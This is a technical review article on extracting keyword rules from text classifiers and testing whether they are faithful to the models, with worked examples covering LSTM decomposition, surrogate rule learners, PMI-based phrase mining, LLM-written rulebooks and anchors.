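# Keyword Rules Extracted from Text Classifiers: Faithful, Meaningful or Spurious?

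## Keyword rules and the questions asked of them

A keyword rule, written "pattern → label", means that a particular trained classifier gives a text that label when the pattern appears in it. The pattern is a word, a phrase or a small set of words. Researchers extract such rules because a person can read through a list of phrases in an afternoon but can't directly read the millions of numbers that make up a modern classifier.

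Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, extracted the rule "worst customer service ever → negative" from a neural network that classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, extracted a rule of the same form, "because he's → negative", from a classifier of film reviews. Most readers will accept the Yelp rule at once, since the phrase is a complaint, but will suspect the film rule, since "because he's" expresses no opinion.

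That suspicion is about the phrase, but the rule is a claim about a classifier. Zhang and colleagues put "because he's" into other passages of review text on which the classifier was nearly undecided, and kept the rule only if the average score for "negative" across the altered texts was above 0.7. Many of these texts are barely English, so the test is not conclusive, but it is some evidence that the phrase pushes this classifier towards "negative". Murdoch and Szlam ranked phrases by a score for how much each one contributed to the network's output in real reviews. They did not test their Yelp phrase by putting it into other texts.

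### Classifiers, tokens and explanations

A text classifier takes a text and returns one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a review, or spam or not spam for an email. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, describe two ways to build one. People can write the rules by hand, for example by sending every email that contains "Dear Winner" to the spam folder. Such rules break easily when the data change, and people are not good at thinking them up for some tasks. More commonly, a program learns from a training set, a collection of texts each paired with its correct label.

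The "correct" label here is whatever the makers of the collection decided. In the Yelp data that Murdoch and Szlam used, a review with four or five stars counts as positive and one with one or two stars as negative, regardless of its wording. Their training set held 560,000 reviews, and they kept another 38,000 for testing. Testing on separate reviews matters because a model can fit its training texts perfectly and still do badly on others (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *N-gram Language Models*).

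Before a classifier processes a text, software splits it into tokens. These are often whole words, but Columbia University's *COMS 4705* course notes explain that a token vocabulary also includes pieces of words, which combine to form longer words. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, such as the bigram (2-gram) "not worth" or the trigram "not worth the". Many researchers count tokens instead, so "because he's" may have a length of two, three or four, depending on how the software handles the apostrophe.

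An explanation can concern one prediction or a whole classifier. *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the first kind with a minimal set of words whose removal from one text would change its label. A global explanation covers the classifier's behaviour on all texts. In an example from *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), an applicant's income may be enough to explain one decision of a loan model yet have little relevance to the model overall, because other decisions depend on combinations of features. Similarly, finding that one review was labelled negative because of the word "manager" does not establish the rule "manager → negative", which is a claim about the whole classifier.

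Researchers also extract other kinds of rules. *J-Miner* (2026) recovers compact rules from fine-tuned language models, but these rules combine internal cues, such as signs of promotion in a text message, that need not correspond to any single word.

### One word, two tables

In an invented collection of 1,000 restaurant reviews, none from the training set, half have the correct label "negative" and half "positive". The word "manager" appears in 50 of the 1,000 reviews.

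| | Correct label negative | Correct label positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "manager" | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Lacks "manager" | 470 | 480 | 950 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A classifier now labels the same reviews. It also outputs "negative" 500 times, but it distributes those outputs differently.

| | Classifier outputs negative | Classifier outputs positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
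| Contains "manager" | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Lacks "manager" | 455 | 495 | 950 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Support is the number of texts that contain the pattern, here 50. Coverage is the share of texts to which the rule applies, here 5%. Neither depends on the labels, so both are the same in the two tables. Some papers define coverage differently. Ramon and colleagues define it as a count of texts, and *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines it as the share of texts with a given label that contain the pattern. For "manager" and the correct label "negative", that share would be 30 out of 500, or 6%.

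Word rules normally have low coverage. Ramon and colleagues cite a model that predicted personal traits from Facebook "likes". Liking the page "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, but users had liked an average of only 170 of the 55,814 pages, so the page had no bearing on most of the model's predictions of high intelligence.

Label precision is the share of texts containing the pattern for which the rule's label is correct, in this case 30 out of 50, or 60%. Prediction precision is the share of those texts to which the classifier gives the rule's label, in this case 45 out of 50, or 90%. Here it is measured on real reviews, not altered ones.

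The odds ratio compares texts that contain the pattern with texts that lack it. Among reviews with "manager", the odds that the correct label is negative are 30 to 20, or 1.5. Among reviews without it, they are 470 to 480, or 0.98. Dividing 1.5 by 0.98 gives an odds ratio of 1.53. A ratio of 1 would mean no association.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often the word and the label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

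PMI = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

For the correct labels, the joint share is 0.03 and the share under independence is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The ratio is 1.2, and its base-2 logarithm, the PMI, is 0.26. A PMI of zero means independence. Zhang and colleagues divide PMI by −log p(word, label), so the result lies between −1 and 1. The normalised score is 1 only if neither the word nor the label occurs without the other, so a rare word cannot come near 1 for a common label. Even if the classifier had output "negative" for all 50 "manager" reviews, the score would be only 0.23.

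| Measure | Against correct labels | Against predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 50 | 50 |
| Coverage | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 60% (label precision) | 90% (prediction precision) |
| Odds ratio | 1.53 | 9.79 |
| PMI (base 2) | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Normalised PMI | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The tables differ on how strongly "manager" goes with "negative" because the classifier output "negative" for 45 of the 50 reviews containing the word, while only 30 were negative by correct label. It therefore got at least 15 of the 50 wrong. The difference can also go the other way. If "bland" appeared in 40 reviews, 36 of them negative by correct label, and the classifier output "negative" for only 20, label precision would be 90% and prediction precision 50%.

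Readers therefore need to know which labels a researcher counted. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, computed PMI from the correct labels of a training set, so their scores describe the data. Zhang and colleagues computed it from a model's predictions on the training texts. But a classifier that has fitted those texts closely will reproduce most of their correct labels, so the two sets of scores may be almost the same.

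All of these measures are unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs in only one review, a negative one, has a label precision of 100% and a PMI of 1, well above "manager" in either table, and calculating its odds ratio requires dividing by zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a minimum support of 20 texts for their film reviews and 100 for a collection of single sentences. Gururangan and colleagues add 100 to the raw counts before computing PMI. The word seen once then counts as 101 negative against 100 positive, and its score drops almost to zero.

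### Four questions

Neither table settles whether "manager → negative" is a good rule, because "good" covers four separate questions:

1. Is the association between pattern and label more than chance?
2. Does the rule predict the classifier's outputs?
3. Does the classifier depend on the pattern?
4. Does the pattern bear on the correct label?

The answers for "manager" are mixed. Fifty tosses of a fair coin give 30 or more heads about one time in ten, so the word's link with the correct label could easily be an accident of this sample. Its link with the classifier's outputs is very unlikely to be an accident, because 45 or more heads would turn up only about twice in a billion tries. The rule predicts the outputs well, but we don't know whether the classifier depends on the word. People who mention the manager may also write "rude" and "refund", and the classifier may be responding only to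 those words. Testing this requires editing the reviews and running the classifier again. Diners mention managers in praise as well as in complaint, so the word's meaning gives little reason to expect a link with the correct label.

Suppose a researcher collects positive reviews from one website and negative reviews from another, and the positive site ends every review with "read more". The rule "read more → positive" captures an association far beyond chance, and it will hold in new data from the same two sites, but the words have no bearing on whether anyone enjoyed a meal. This is a dataset artefact, a stable association that comes from how people wrote, selected or labelled the texts. Gururangan and colleagues found real artefacts in datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers often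 wrote contradicting sentences by adding a negation, so words such as "nobody" and "never" became strong signs of contradiction. The fault is in the mix of examples, and the researchers stress that no single example is wrong for containing a negation.

A rule can predict a classifier's outputs even if the classifier doesn't depend on the rule's keywords. For example, "forty minutes → negative" could have a prediction precision of 95% because people who waited forty minutes also call the service slow and the food cold. Deleting "forty minutes" from all of those reviews could leave every prediction unchanged.

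The reverse happens with "not → negative". Deleting "not" from "not good" or "not bad" may well flip the output, which would show that the classifier depends on the word. But the flips go in opposite directions, so if the two uses are about equally common, the rule predicts the outputs no better than chance.

The rule "insipid → negative" fails because the word is rare. The word criticizes food, so it is directly relevant to the correct label. But if it occurs in only two of 1,000 reviews, both negative, the match could easily be chance, since two coin tosses both come up heads one time in four. A classifier trained on few examples of the word may also have learned nothing about it.

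Experiments show similar splits. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on natural language inference and looked for pairs with a word such as "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other. The pattern had an odds ratio of 10.01 with the label "contradiction" and a label precision of 83%, but for both models it failed their test of whether the model depends on it. The test probably had too few examples to reach significance, since only about 1% of the contradictions contained the pattern, and removing it lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 percentage points on average, about as much as for some patterns that passed.

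For sentiment, they found ten patterns of praise or criticism words in each of two review collections, with average odds ratios near 5 and average label precision above 80%. Thirteen of the twenty patterns occurred often enough to test, and BERT depended on none of those thirteen. The edits removed the words but were meant to keep the review's opinion, so the result shows that BERT could do without these particular words, not that it ignores praise and criticism.

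### Faithfulness and plausibility

People tend to judge a rule by whether it looks sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to humans. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. A keyword rule does not describe a whole reasoning process, so we can call it faithful if the classifier's output depends on the pattern. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applies the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness to classifiers of legal texts.

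A plausible explanation that is not faithful may be the worst case. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's real grounds. They also show why an explanation's usefulness is not evidence of faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with any prediction.

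From this they draw two requirements for testing faithfulness. The test must not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. It must not use correct labels either, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. The 60% label precision of "manager → negative" therefore does not count against its faithfulness. When Zhang and colleagues asked four machine-learning developers to mark extracted rules as "wrong reasons", they were measuring plausibility. A rule marked this way is useful for finding faults only if it is also faithful.

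The literature conflates two of the four questions, whether rules reproduce a classifier's outputs and whether they are faithful to it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that were true, any list of rules that reproduced all of a classifier's outputs would have to be faithful to it. But the assumption can fail on any finite collection of texts. Suppose "manager" and "rude" always occur together in a set of reviews. A classifier that outputs "negative" when a review contains "manager" will then agree on every review with one that outputs "negative" when a review contains "rude". The rule "manager → negative" predicts both classifiers perfectly, although only the first depends on the word "manager".

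Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be faithful in every case, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful it is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. For example, the rule "manager → negative" might be faithful for a two-line review, where deleting "manager" flips the output, but not for a full page of complaints, where deleting it changes nothing.

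## Extracting rules that describe a whole classifier

Researchers have extracted keyword rules for whole classifiers in three main ways: scoring phrases with the network's internal numbers, training a simpler model to imitate the network, and counting how often phrases occur with each output. More recently, they have also had language models write the rules.

### Reading phrases off the network

Murdoch and Szlam took their Yelp phrases from a long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, the cell state, after each word. Write c_j for the cell state after word j, and T for the position of the last word. To classify the text, the network squeezes every number in the final state into the range from −1 to 1 with the function tanh. It then scales the results by another list of numbers, the output gate o_T, and takes a weighted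 sum, with separate weights W_i for each class i. The probability of class i is proportional to the exponential of that sum:

exp( W_i · [ o_T × tanh(c_T) ] )

The state starts at zero, so tanh(c_T) equals the sum of all the changes in tanh(c) from one word to the next. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, the expression splits exactly into one factor per word:

β(i, j) = exp( W_i · [ o_T × ( tanh(c_j) − tanh(c_(j−1)) ) ] )

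A word with a factor above 1 raised the score for class i, and a word with a factor below 1 lowered it. In the invented review "food was bland", for example, the weighted sum for "negative" might be 0.1 after "food", still 0.1 after "was" and 1.2 after "bland". The three factors would then be 1.1, 1 and 3.0, and their product would be exp(1.2), or 3.3.

Murdoch and Szlam found that these factors gave many false positives, because later words can erase what an earlier word added. With each new word, the network multiplies the cell state by "forget gates", which are numbers between 0 and 1. If a word adds 0.8 to one entry of the state and the next two forget gates for that entry are 0.5 and 0.25, only 0.1 remains. They therefore computed a second version of the factors, called additive cell decomposition, from what is left of each word's contribution at the end of the text.

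The factor for a phrase is the product of the factors for its words. To score a phrase for "negative", Murdoch and Szlam average its "negative" factor over every place where the phrase occurs, then divide by the average of its "positive" factor:

score for negative = average factor for negative / average factor for positive

If a phrase occurs twice, with factors of 4 and 6 for negative and 0.5 and 0.3 for positive, averaging these gives it a score for negative of 5 / 0.4 = 12.5. Its score for positive is the inverse, 0.08, so the phrase gets the label "negative". Because scoring every possible phrase would take too long, the search covers only runs of one to five consecutive words that each raised the score for a class by more than a tenth (a factor above 1.1).

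Sorting the phrases by score, highest first, gives a rule list. To classify a new review, a program looks for each phrase in turn, and the first one it finds determines the label. Phrases further down the list have no effect, even if ten of them appear in the review and all have the opposite label.

Murdoch and Szlam tested the lists on the Yelp reviews and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of single sentences from film reviews. For comparison, they built a list from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly.

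| Accuracy on test texts (%) | Yelp | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 |
| Rule list, additive cell decomposition | 86.5 | 76.2 |
| Rule list, factors that ignore forgetting | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| Rule list, gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 |

All three lists come from the same kind of search on the same LSTM, so the differences on Yelp are good evidence that the decomposition finds more informative phrases in long reviews. Random guessing would give 50%, and the gradient list is not far above that. On the film sentences, the simpler factors did slightly better than the decomposition, by about 22 sentences out of 1,821.

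The table measures accuracy on the correct labels, not agreement with the LSTM, so we can only work out a range for how often each list agrees with it. On Yelp, the LSTM is wrong on 4.7% of reviews and the best list on 13.5%. Since there are only two labels, they must disagree on at least 8.8% of reviews and could disagree on as many as 18.2%. On the film sentences, the LSTM and the decomposition list disagree on between 11.1% and 36.5%.

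Good accuracy also doesn't show that a rule list reflects this particular network. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) trained a logistic regression on the Yelp reviews, a much simpler model that adds up one weight per n-gram. It reached 94.3% accuracy, well above any of the rule lists, without using an LSTM.

The published phrases look sensible, such as "hidden gem" and "never go back there" for Yelp, and "poorly executed" and "fart jokes" for films. But Murdoch and Szlam selected them from the top of the lists, so we can't tell how much of the full lists is as sensible.

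Some of the noise comes from the first-match rule. Murdoch and Szlam give examples of sentences from film reviews that the LSTM classified correctly and the rule list got wrong. The list labelled one sentence "positive" because it contained "is a great", although the reviewer said Hollywood had wasted a great subject. It labelled another "negative" because of the word "mess", although the sentence called the film a gorgeous, breath-taking mess. Both phrases are reasonable signs of opinion in general, but once one matches, the rest of the sentence can't change the label.

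The averages can add noise too. Factors are exponentials, so a single occurrence can dominate the average. A phrase with a factor of 50 in one review and 1 in nine others averages 5.9, the same as a phrase with a factor of 5.9 in all ten. Requiring a minimum number of occurrences would have limited this, but Murdoch and Szlam don't mention one.

A more basic problem is that the factor for a word also depends on the other words in the text. It contains the change from the previous cell state, which depends on all the earlier words, and the output gate at the end of the text, which depends on every word. Murdoch and colleagues give the example "used to be my favorite". In their logistic regression, "favorite" is a strongly positive word, with a weight in the 93rd percentile. The 2017 decomposition and three other methods all scored it as neutral or negative here, because the phrase as a whole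 is negative.

Their alternative, contextual decomposition, keeps two running totals through the LSTM, one for what comes from the chosen phrase alone and one for everything that involves other words. It rates "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. On the film sentences, its word scores correlated at 0.76 with the logistic regression weights. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, reached 0.72, and the other methods reached at most 0.51. On Yelp, contextual decomposition had no such lead, with 0.52 against 0.34 to 0.56 for the others.

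The phrase score averages over many reviews, which removes some of this influence from context but not influence that is present every time the phrase appears. If "forty minutes" nearly always follows complaints about slow service, its average factor will include the effect of those complaints on the cell state.

Most current language models are transformers, which have no cell state to decompose. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) applies the same general idea to them, extracting patterns such as "Vancouver … speaks → English" from the components that relate tokens to each other. These patterns describe features inside a network rather than the labels of a classifier. They are also incomplete for most real models, because the method ignores the layers that process each token separately.

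### Training a simpler model to imitate the network

A surrogate is a simple model trained to reproduce the outputs of a more complex one. It learns from ordinary texts, each paired with the label the classifier gave it instead of the correct label. Ramon and colleagues explain that this brings the surrogate much closer to the classifier. If the surrogate is a set of if-then rules, people can read it.

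Each word rule covers so few documents that a surrogate may need hundreds of them to imitate a text classifier well. Ramon and colleagues avoid this by grouping related words into broader features before extracting rules, but the resulting rules no longer contain keywords.

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, kept the individual words and used the network to decide which ones to offer to the rule learner. Their classifier was a small neural network that sorted newsgroup posts into space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. It took 30,346 word features as input, each with a value that depended on how often the word occurred in the post and how rare it was elsewhere. The procedure has four steps:

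1. For each post, compute the gradient of the predicted class's output with respect to each word. This is the word's importance.
2. Multiply each importance by the word's input value and keep only the sign. The result is 1 if the word is present and favours the predicted class, −1 if it is present and counts against it, and normally 0 if it is absent.
3. Keep the 1,000 most informative words.
4. Train a rule learner on these signs, with the network's outputs as the labels.

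The rule learner, RIPPER, builds a rule by adding one condition at a time to fit part of the data, then deletes conditions that don't help on another part. It sets aside the posts the finished rule covers and starts the next rule. It does this separately for each class, and any post left at the end is assigned to "others".

The rules matched the network with an F-score of 0.80. An F-score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of posts the rules assigned to a class that the network also put there, and recall is the share of the network's posts in that class that the rules found. Sushil and colleagues averaged the scores over the four classes. Precision was 0.95 and recall was 0.69, so the rules usually agreed with the network when they named a class but missed almost a third of its decisions.

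Many rules are unsurprising. One assigns posts in which "space" has the value 1 to the space class, and it matched the network on 116 of 118 posts. Others are less obvious. Posts with both "thanks" and "advance" are assigned to electronics, presumably because people went there to ask for help. Another rule assigns posts with "photography" to medicine, and it matched the network on all 13 posts it covers. Some rules work by elimination. One electronics rule requires "used" to be present and eight other words, including "key" and "medication", to be absent.

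The order of the rules affects how many posts each one covers. "Voltage → electronics" covers only eight posts, but it comes after thirteen other rules, so the count includes only the posts those rules left over, not every post containing the word. Some later rules cover very few posts. One, covering three posts, predicts space when "idea" has the value 1 and "probably" has the value −1. Another, covering four, predicts medicine when "don" (from "don't") and "just" both have the value −1. A thousand words form about half a million pairs, so a search among them will find some that fit three or four posts by chance.

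The signs create a subtler problem because they record a word's effect on the class that the network chose for that post. "Circuit = 1" means that the post contains "circuit" and that the word favoured the network's choice. If the network had put the post into medicine, "circuit" would probably have had the value −1. The rule learner's input thus contains hints about the output that the rules are supposed to predict, and some of the 0.80 may come from those hints. Because the signs depend on the network's choice, nobody can apply these rules to a new post without first running the network on it.

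The score is optimistic for two more reasons. Sushil and colleagues learned the rules from the network's outputs on the test posts and measured the match on the same posts. They also ran the rule learner with 50 random seeds and many settings for the minimum number of posts a rule must cover, and reported the best result. Across these runs, the scores for each class had a standard deviation between 10% and 18%.

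They chose the best run, reasoning that a poor set of rules might reflect a poor run of the learner and not the network. But even the good runs produced different rules. For electronics, rule sets that scored within 1% of the best shared on average only 52% of their rules with the chosen set, although the sets gave the same answer on 94% of posts. When several words tend to occur together, the learner may pick any one of them and leave out the rest. A word's appearance in the published list is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it more than on the words that usually occur with it.

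In *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) avoided the earlier reuse of test texts by learning the rules from the network's outputs on its training texts, then measuring how well the rules matched the network's outputs on unseen texts. They also replaced single words with skipgrams, short phrases that may have gaps, so that a rule can distinguish "no evidence of infection" from "infection".

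To check the rules against a known answer, they assembled 70,000 artificial patient records from real clinical sentences. They labelled a record "septic" if it affirmed an infection and at least two signs of inflammation, such as a fast heartbeat. For four LSTMs trained on these records, the rules matched the models' outputs on unseen records with F-scores between 98.2% and 99.97%, and one of the published rules is close to the labelling rule. Rules learned without gradients, only from which skipgrams were present, scored between 75.7% and 84.3%.

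Results on real data were mixed. For a classifier that detected sepsis from discharge notes, 16 rules reached 97.9%, and the first two showed that the classifier picked up direct mentions of the word "sepsis". Without discharge notes, the method needed 196 rules and reached only 77.3%. For film sentences, 87 rules reached 80.2%. One of these rules predicts "negative" when a question mark has high importance, which held for 81 of 82 sentences.

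The importance values in this method still refer to the predicted class, so they contain hints about the answer. The rules learned without gradients had no such hints, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better rules.

### Counting phrases that go with an output

Zhang and colleagues don't use the inside of the network at all. They run the classifier on its training texts, record its outputs, and search the texts for frequent sequences of tokens. A sequence-mining program called DESQ-COUNT finds every sequence that reaches the minimum support. They then score each sequence against each predicted label by normalised PMI (NPMI):

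NPMI = PMI / ( −log p(sequence, label) )

The division greatly affects the ranking. Suppose a classifier labels half of 2,000 film reviews "negative". The phrase "was supposed to be" appears in 40 of them, and 36 of those get the label "negative". The phrase "the plot" appears in 400, and 300 of those do.

| | "was supposed to be" | "the plot" |
|---|---|---|
| P(negative given the phrase) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
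| Ratio to P(negative) = 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Base-2 logarithm of the ratio (PMI) | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| P(phrase and negative) | 0.018 | 0.15 |
| −log2 of that share | 5.80 | 2.74 |
| NPMI | 0.15 | 0.21 |

When "was supposed to be" appears, it predicts the output better than "the plot" does, and plain PMI ranks it first. NPMI puts "the plot" ahead because that phrase is ten times as common. Favouring common phrases keeps very rare ones from ranking too high, but it also raises bland ones, and a reader may take their high rank as a sign that the classifier has learned something odd.

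Zhang and colleagues applied this to film reviews and to the Stanford Sentiment sentences. They also applied it to two datasets of paired texts. MultiRC pairs a passage with a question about it, and CLIMATE-FEVER pairs a claim about climate change with a document that may be relevant. For these pairs, a pattern consists of one sequence from each text.

| Collection | Minimum support | Frequent patterns | Patterns that passed the NPMI filter |
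|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | 350 | 228 (65%) |
| Stanford Sentiment | 100 | 125 | 67 (54%) |
| MultiRC | 200 | 547 | 130 (24%) |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 200 | 272 | 79 (29%) |

They kept patterns with a "substantial" correlation but give no cut-off, so another team could not reproduce these numbers from the description alone. The other settings also limited which patterns the search could find. For film reviews, it covered only sequences of 4 to 10 tokens, so it could not find single words such as "dull", however much the classifier depends on them. The method allows gaps, but all the experiments used consecutive tokens, so a pattern like "not … good" could not appear.

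The main weakness is that a phrase can be correlated with an output without influencing it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, every book review in the training data is positive and every film review is negative, so "this book → positive" can score highly even for a classifier whose output depends only on praise. They therefore treat the patterns that pass the filter as candidates and test each one in other texts.

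### Rulebooks written by language models

A language model can also write rules in ordinary sentences. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a classifier around a rulebook written this way. They tested it on three tasks with long texts: deciding whether a non-disclosure agreement supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a given statement; predicting from a paper's reviews whether a conference accepted it; and predicting from a discharge summary whether the patient returned to hospital.

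The process starts with an empty rulebook and a default label, such as "not readmitted", and goes through 180 labelled texts in six batches. One language model checks each rule against each text and reports whether the rule applies. If a rule applies but gives the wrong label, a second model suggests exceptions, and the program has the rule rewritten using them. If no rule applies and the default label is wrong, the models write a new rule for the case. All versions of the rules go into a pool. After each batch, the program searches the pool for the set of at most eight rules that does best on 400 other labelled texts, with a small penalty for each extra rule.

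Because each rule works independently, the program can store each rule's answers and combine them later. Applying ten rules to 400 texts takes 4,000 calls to the language model, while testing every combination of the ten rules with fresh calls would take about 400,000.

The final rulebooks have only five rules for contracts, two for paper reviews and four for readmission. One readmission rule applies when a patient leaves hospital after major surgery with an unresolved complication, for instance with a urinary catheter still in place. It makes an exception for routine discharges, which a keyword rule such as "catheter → readmitted" could not do.

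Zhou and colleagues compared the rulebooks with the same language model reasoning step by step without rules. With the rulebooks, the average F-score over the classes rose from 0.743 to 0.790 for contracts and from 0.517 to 0.597 for readmission. For paper reviews it rose from 0.789 to 0.795, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.71).

These rules are instructions that the classifier follows, so deleting one changes the classifier. They don't describe an earlier classifier, whereas Murdoch and Szlam extracted their phrases from an LSTM that already existed. A rule extracted that way can be wrong about the LSTM.

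The wording can still mislead, because a language model decides whether a rule applies and may interpret it differently than a person would. One rule for paper reviews is titled "Positive-leaning Mixed Reviews Override Critique" but assigns the label "reject", so someone who read only the title would expect the opposite label. Zhou and colleagues point out that the title, which a language model wrote, describes the rule's exceptions.

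Noise can also come from the small number of texts. Some exceptions seem to come from a single case. For example, the readmission rule on cancer and transplants excludes old transplants with mild kidney injury, and one of the rule's worked examples is a patient who closely fits that description. Choosing the best of many combinations on 400 texts also favours rules that happen to suit those texts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give it as a reason not to insist on finding the best combination.

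In a later stage, Zhou and colleagues gave a large model the rulebook to reason with, and trained a smaller model on the large model's correct answers. They then trained the smaller model further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels. The smaller model is not given the rulebook when it classifies a text, so it may no longer follow the rules. Its final version gave the same label as the rulebook on 85% to 90% of test texts, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the rulebook describes most of its decisions.

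The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The rulebook and the smaller model are both meant to predict the correct labels, and both usually do, so they would often agree even if they worked in unrelated ways. A small model trained without the rulebook would be a useful comparison, but the agreement figures don't include one. On contracts, reinforcement learning lowered agreement from 89.9% to 84.6% while raising the F-score from 0.817 to 0.851, so at least some of what the model learned there is not in the rulebook.

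## Rules for single predictions and the word lists built from them

A rule that works for most texts can still fail on a particular one. Murdoch and Szlam's rule list, for example, labelled a complaint "positive" because it contained "is a great". Another approach is to look within a single text for words that are enough to keep the classifier's prediction the same. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) called such a set of words an anchor. Other researchers have since combined the anchors of thousands of texts into word lists that describe a whole classifier.

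### What an anchor is

Ribeiro and colleagues trained an LSTM to classify reviews as positive or negative. It labelled the sentence "This movie is not bad" positive, and the anchor for this prediction is the pair "not" and "bad". To check the pair, a program makes many copies of the sentence, keeping "not" and "bad" but sometimes replacing the other words with random ones. One copy might read "This film was not bad". The program then runs the classifier on the copies and counts how often the label is still "positive".

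Write x for the original text, f(x) for the label the classifier gives it, and A for the set of words to keep. The program draws its copies z from a distribution D(z | A), in which every text contains the words in A. The precision of A is the probability that a copy gets the same label as the original:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) ), with z drawn from D(z | A)

A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. The rule "not bad → positive" therefore means that the classifier labels at least 95% of the altered copies containing both words "positive". This prediction precision is measured on altered texts and could be quite different on real reviews.

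One reason is word order. In every copy of this sentence, "not" comes directly before "bad", but Ribeiro and colleagues present the rule as applying to any sentence that contains both words. The copies provide no evidence about how the LSTM would label "The acting is bad and the plot is not clever", which also contains both words.

The words in an anchor may also be unnecessary for the prediction. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, considered a classifier that outputs "positive" if a review contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". They proved that for a review with all three words, an exhaustive search for anchors returns "good" alone, because it is the shortest rule that works. Deleting "good" would not change the prediction, because the review would still contain "not" and "bad".

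### How the search works

A sentence of 20 different words contains more than a million possible sets of words, too many to test. Ribeiro and colleagues build up candidates one word at a time:

1. Start with an empty rule and make one candidate from each word in the text.
2. Draw altered copies for each candidate and estimate its precision.
3. Keep the ten candidates with the highest estimates and extend each of them by one more word.
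4. Repeat the last two steps. Of all the candidates that reach the threshold, return the one with the widest coverage.

The program draws most of its copies for candidates with similar estimates, and stops when there is 95% confidence that the chosen candidate is within 0.1 of the best available. It needs more copies to decide whether a candidate is an anchor. If 96 of 100 copies keep their label, the true precision could easily be below 0.95, so the program continues sampling until it can place the precision above or below 0.95 with confidence.

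Coverage here is the probability that an altered copy contains the anchor's words when the program hasn't fixed any words in advance, rather than the share of real texts that contain them. Adding a word to a rule can only lower its coverage, so once the program has found one anchor, it can drop every candidate with lower coverage.

The search always finds an anchor, because a rule that keeps every word of the text has a precision of 1. If the classifier is nearly undecided, the anchor may need almost every word. In one example, a classifier gave a man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000 a year, and the anchor needed nine of the twelve facts about him. Such an anchor applies to few other people and reveals little except that the classifier was nearly undecided.

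### The claim that anchors are faithful

Ribeiro and colleagues developed anchors partly in response to their earlier method, LIME, which explains a prediction by giving each word a positive or negative weight. For one sentence, LIME gave "not" a positive weight, and a reader might wrongly conclude that "not" is positive in other sentences too. An anchor makes clear when it applies, and the program has already checked it against the classifier, so Ribeiro and colleagues describe anchors as "by construction faithful".

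A study of 26 students with some training in machine learning tested whether anchors help people predict a classifier's outputs. Two of the four tasks used classifiers of tabular data, one predicting salaries and the other whether released prisoners would be arrested again. The other two used a system that answers questions about an image, with a different image for each task. None of the tasks involved a text classifier.

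Participants saw some of a model's predictions, first without explanations and then with one or two. After each round, they predicted the model's outputs for new cases or answered "I don't know". The table shows the share of cases in which they made a prediction, followed by the share of those predictions that were right.

| Predictions made / predictions right | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
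|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 80% / 55% | 89% / 68% | 43% / 100% |
| Rearrest | 64% / 83% | 55% / 98% | 25% / 98% |
| First image | 40% / 62% | 72% / 58% | 32% / 93% |
| Second image | 31% / 68% | 54% / 76% | 27% / 99% |

With an anchor, people were nearly always right when they made a prediction, but they made far fewer predictions than with LIME. Multiplying the share of cases they predicted by the share of those predictions that were right gives a rough count of correct predictions per 100 cases. For salaries, this is 43 with an anchor and 61 with LIME, and LIME is also higher in the other three tasks. The study is good evidence that anchors stop people from guessing wrongly, but it doesn't show that they let people predict more of a classifier's behaviour. Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors to LIME, and participants usually needed much less time per prediction with anchors.

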